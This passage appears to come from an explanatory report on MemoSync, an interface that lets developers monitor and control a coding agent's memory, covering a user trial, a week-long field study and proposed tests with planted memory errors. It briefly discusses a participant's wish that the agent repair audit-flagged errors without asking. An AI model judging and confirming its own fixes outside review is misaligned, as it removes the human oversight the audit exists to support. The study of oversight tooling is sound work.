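| Control accuracy | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 | The code applies the rule where he wanted it: 1 | 0.5 |
| Application gap | 5 − 3 = 2 | Not scored | 2 |

Ben's content score for monitoring is perfect, but he expects the rule to apply next week, even though it will disappear when the session ends. Only the combined score reflects this misunderstanding.

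### The trial

Zhang and colleagues recruited 136 people online who had used an AI coding assistant, and kept the 132 who finished all the sessions and passed the attention checks. Each person built an apartment-rental website and a car-rental website, in varying order, with two sessions per website. Participants took a median of 131 minutes to finish the study. They couldn't copy the instructions into the chat, so they had to tell the agent in their own words what to build.

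All of them used the same agent, Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They were in three groups of 44:

- **Automatic memory:** The agent saved up to 50 items without asking. People could read a summary and request changes in the chat, but they couldn't edit an item directly.
- **Shared file:** The person and the agent both wrote to a text file, and the software put the whole file into the context for every request.
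- **MemoSync:** People used the full interface, including its approvals, citations and audit.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked the websites against a rubric worth 30 points in total.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Monitoring accuracy, content only | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Memory alignment, content only | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
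| Application gap, on the five-point scale | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Monitoring actions per person | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Control actions per person | 25.3 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

On the 30-point rubric, the MemoSync group averaged about 17.9 points, the automatic group 14.3 and the shared-file group 15.3. The MemoSync group's lead over each of the other two was statistically significant on every measure in the table.

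People who could open and edit the whole memory file knew its contents least well. They had probably lost track of it as it grew, like the developers in the earlier interviews. A company therefore can't assume that people with access to the memory know what is in it.

The shared-file group still built significantly better websites than the automatic group. The researchers suggest that the long file kept useful technical details that the automatic system had shortened or discarded. If so, an agent can benefit from a memory that its user barely understands. But that user will struggle to notice when the memory is wrong.

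MemoSync's lead over automatic memory is less certain for scope. Combined monitoring accuracy was 74.3 per cent with MemoSync and 66.2 per cent with automatic memory, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in combined memory alignment, the study's primary measure of alignment, was not significant either. MemoSync scored significantly higher than the shared file on both measures. The two websites in the trial were similar, so a rule carried from one to the other seldom caused trouble, and people had little reason to think about scope.

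MemoSync users did far more checking than the other two groups but did not report more effort. Statistical tests suggested that a medium-sized difference in workload was unlikely, and the study detected no difference in working time or usability ratings. The action counts are less impressive than they look, because MemoSync presents changes for people to approve and each approval counts as a control action, while the other two groups had to decide for themselves when to check.

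### What the scores can't show

The monitoring score has a serious weakness. Every item in the questionnaire was in the store, so the correct answer to "How completely does the agent remember this?" was always 5. Someone who answered 5 every time would get a perfect content score without knowing anything about the memory. The questionnaire's attention check, which was disguised as a memory item, would catch people who didn't read the items but not those who read each one and assumed that the agent remembered it.

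MemoSync users also had a particular reason to make that assumption, because they had approved many of the items themselves. The automatic group might have been seeing the exact wording for the first time, so some doubt was reasonable. MemoSync's higher score may show that people recognised their own approvals, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed an item they had never approved.

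Approval probably affects the alignment score too. If Ana had approved M-12 without noticing the mistake, she would probably also say on a questionnaire that the note matched what she wanted.

None of the scores accounts for missing items. An agent that stored one sentence exactly as Ben wanted it, and forgot his other 20 instructions, could get 100 per cent for memory alignment. The content, scope and combined scores for control accuracy averaged at least 89.9 per cent in every group, so the agents mostly followed the items they had stored. Yet the websites received only about half to three-fifths of the available points. Many of the failures probably involved requirements that no stored item covered.

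Zhang and colleagues argue that MemoSync improved alignment mainly by helping people know what the agent had stored. They base this on a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by an intermediate measure. They estimate that better monitoring raised combined alignment by 20.2 percentage points compared with the shared file, and by 11.0 compared with automatic memory. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 21.5.

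The analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, can't establish what caused the improvement. Each person answered the questions behind both scores in the same questionnaire, and both scores compare an answer about scope with the same stored label. If Ben wants a rule to cover the whole project and assumes that it does, his two scope scores will rise or fall together, even if knowing more about the memory would have changed nothing.

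The better websites are stronger evidence that MemoSync helped, because the marks don't depend on participants' opinions. But MemoSync also changed what the agent read, by selecting memory items for each request, while the other two systems put all the project's memory into the context every time. It also stored and transferred memory differently. Any of these changes could have improved the code even if nobody had looked at the interface.

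MemoSync already led in the first session, when the agent had no earlier session to remember. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the software began saving and selecting useful items from the first request. The reviews may also have prompted people to reread the instructions, or the audit may have caught mistakes. The trial can't separate these explanations.

### A week of ordinary work

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. The researchers asked them to spend at least two hours with it, recorded their actions and interviewed them afterwards. Some usually checked the memory before deciding whether to change anything, while others went straight to editing an item or requiring its use in the next request.

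The interviews include two clear examples of oversight. One developer stopped the agent as soon as it cited the wrong memory item, a mistake that had been hard to spot in the long logs of earlier tools. Another developer wrote a paper while the agent worked, and returned to find that the audit had flagged an instruction the agent hadn't followed. This developer said they would previously have moved on and missed it.

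In the second half of their records, six of the nine gave the agent a larger share of the activity and let it run for longer at a time. Some told the interviewers they had become more willing to delegate. This could be a sensible response to better records, because a developer who can catch up later doesn't need to watch every step. They may also have begun to trust an audit that misses things.

The study can't distinguish between these, because nobody counted the errors the developers missed. The developers also had free, unlimited use of the model for the week, which could encourage anyone to delegate more. To interpret the change, researchers would need to plant mistakes early and late in the week and see whether people still caught them as they delegated more.

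Some participants also wanted fewer confirmations. One thought a stated preference for a naming style should go straight into memory, and another wanted the agent to repair any error the audit found without asking. The first request seems reasonable. The second would let the model decide both whether something was wrong and whether it had fixed it, which would remove the person from the part of the process the audit was meant to support.

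### Ask about items that were never stored

A better test of monitoring would mix real items with false ones. Suppose a questionnaire asks participants whether each of 20 statements is stored in an assistant's memory. Ten are stored, and the other ten, such as "The host paid for Ana's taxi," are just as plausible but never were.

| Participant | Real items called "stored" | False items called "stored" | Score on real items only | Real rate minus false rate |
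|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "stored" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 points |
| Knows the memory fairly well | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 80% | 70 points |

A score based only on real items ranks the wrong person first. Subtracting the false rate gives no credit to someone who always says "stored" or always says "not stored".

Some false items should differ from a real one by a single word. If the store has "The host paid for Ana's trip", the questionnaire could show "The host paid for Ana's flight." Someone who remembers only that there was a note about the host will accept both. The questionnaire should also list instructions the participant gave during the session and have the participant mark the ones the assistant failed to save.

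Participants should answer questions first without the memory screen and then with it. The first answers measure what people know while they work, and the second measure how well they can find out. An interface that improves only the second answers could still be valuable if people know when to open it.

### Plant errors and count the repairs

Knowing what is stored won't help Ana unless someone notices that it is wrong. To test whether the interface helps people notice errors, the company could recruit 60 finance officers and give half of them a plain list of notes and the other half a new interface with sources, histories and a conflict checker. Each officer would review 40 past decisions from a copy of the system. Beforehand, the testers would plant an error behind eight of the decisions and carefully check the other 32.

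The planted errors should include changed words, wrong scopes, outdated facts, a statement from someone else's document and a summary that still repeats a corrected mistake. In some cases, the testers should delete a note the assistant needed. A few errors should favour the employee. Both groups must see the same decisions from the same assistant, so only the display differs, as in the apartment experiments.

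These invented results combine the answers of 30 officers in each group:

| Measure | Plain list | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors noticed | 96 of 240 (40%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |
| Correct interventions | 72 of 240 (30%) | 120 of 240 (50%) |
| Confirmed repairs | 24 of 240 (10%) | 84 of 240 (35%) |
| False alarms | 48 of 960 (5%) | 96 of 960 (10%) |
| Average time per decision | 50 seconds | 65 seconds |
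| Trust, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The largest gain is in confirmed repairs, perhaps because the new interface has a button for re-running a claim. A test that stopped once people had noticed the errors would miss most of this benefit. The trust rating would show neither this benefit nor the doubling in false alarms.

Each officer contributed eight of the 240 answers in each column, so the answers are not independent and the testers should compare averages per officer. The officers noticed an average of 3.2 errors with the list and 4.8 with the new interface. If the standard deviation between officers is 2 errors, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 errors, or 7 to 33 percentage points. The interface probably helps, but 60 officers are too few to show by how much.

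Whether the company should adopt it depends on how common errors are. Suppose the officers review 1,000 real decisions, of which 2 per cent are wrong:

| Expected result in 1,000 decisions | Plain list | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 20 |
| Confirmed repairs | 2 | 7 |
| False alarms | 49 | 98 |

The new interface leads to five more repairs. It also adds 250 minutes of reading and 49 false alarms, which would take another 245 minutes to clear at five minutes each. Each extra repair therefore takes about 99 minutes. That is probably worthwhile for a wrongly refused claim of 420 euros, but not for a mistake about someone's preferred date format.

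These estimates assume that people are as alert when one decision in 50 is wrong as when one in five is. People may be less alert when errors are rare, because someone who has just read 40 correct decisions in a row has less reason to look closely at the next. The company should run a longer version of the test with rare errors before relying on the estimates.

### Test the errors that the interface misses

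The average can also hide a new weakness. Suppose the conflict checker flags half of the planted errors and misses the other half:

| Planted errors noticed | Plain list | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the checker flags | 48 of 120 (40%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Errors that the checker misses | 48 of 120 (40%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |

The plain list has no checker, so its users do equally well on the errors a checker would flag and the ones it would miss. Users of the new interface catch nearly everything its checker flags but fewer of the other errors than users of the plain list do, probably because they skip what the checker hasn't marked, as some users of *Semantic Commit* did. In this example, the new interface is better overall only if the checker flags more than a sixth of the errors. Testers therefore need to include errors they know the checker will miss, because testing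 only with errors it was built to find will make the interface look better than it is.

The company can use the same method to test whether people's trust is justified. It could give two groups the same interface, but show one group an assistant that gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong and the other an assistant that gets 30 per cent wrong. If average trust is 5.6 in the first group and 5.5 in the second, the interface is reassuring people almost regardless of how well the assistant works.

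### Separate visibility from better memory

To find out how much of a gain like MemoSync's comes from the display, researchers could vary the display and the selection of items independently. They would need four groups. These invented task scores show how the results might look:

| Items in the context | Memory hidden from the user | Memory visible to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the store | 48% | 50% |
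| A selection for each request | 57% | 60% |

Comparing all four groups shows that selecting items adds nine or ten points, while making them visible adds only two or three. If researchers compared only the first group with the last, they would find a 12-point gain and might attribute it to the display. The display could still be worth having if it helped people notice planted errors, which a score for the finished website might not reveal.

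The selection has to be identical in the two groups that use it. If the researchers want to let people change which items the agent reads, they need a fifth group for that. Otherwise, they will again mix the effect of people seeing the memory with the effect of giving the agent a different one.

Testers should use a separate copy of the memory store for all these experiments and delete it afterwards. If a planted note such as "The host paid for Ana's taxi" reached the live system, Ana's next claim could be refused because of it.
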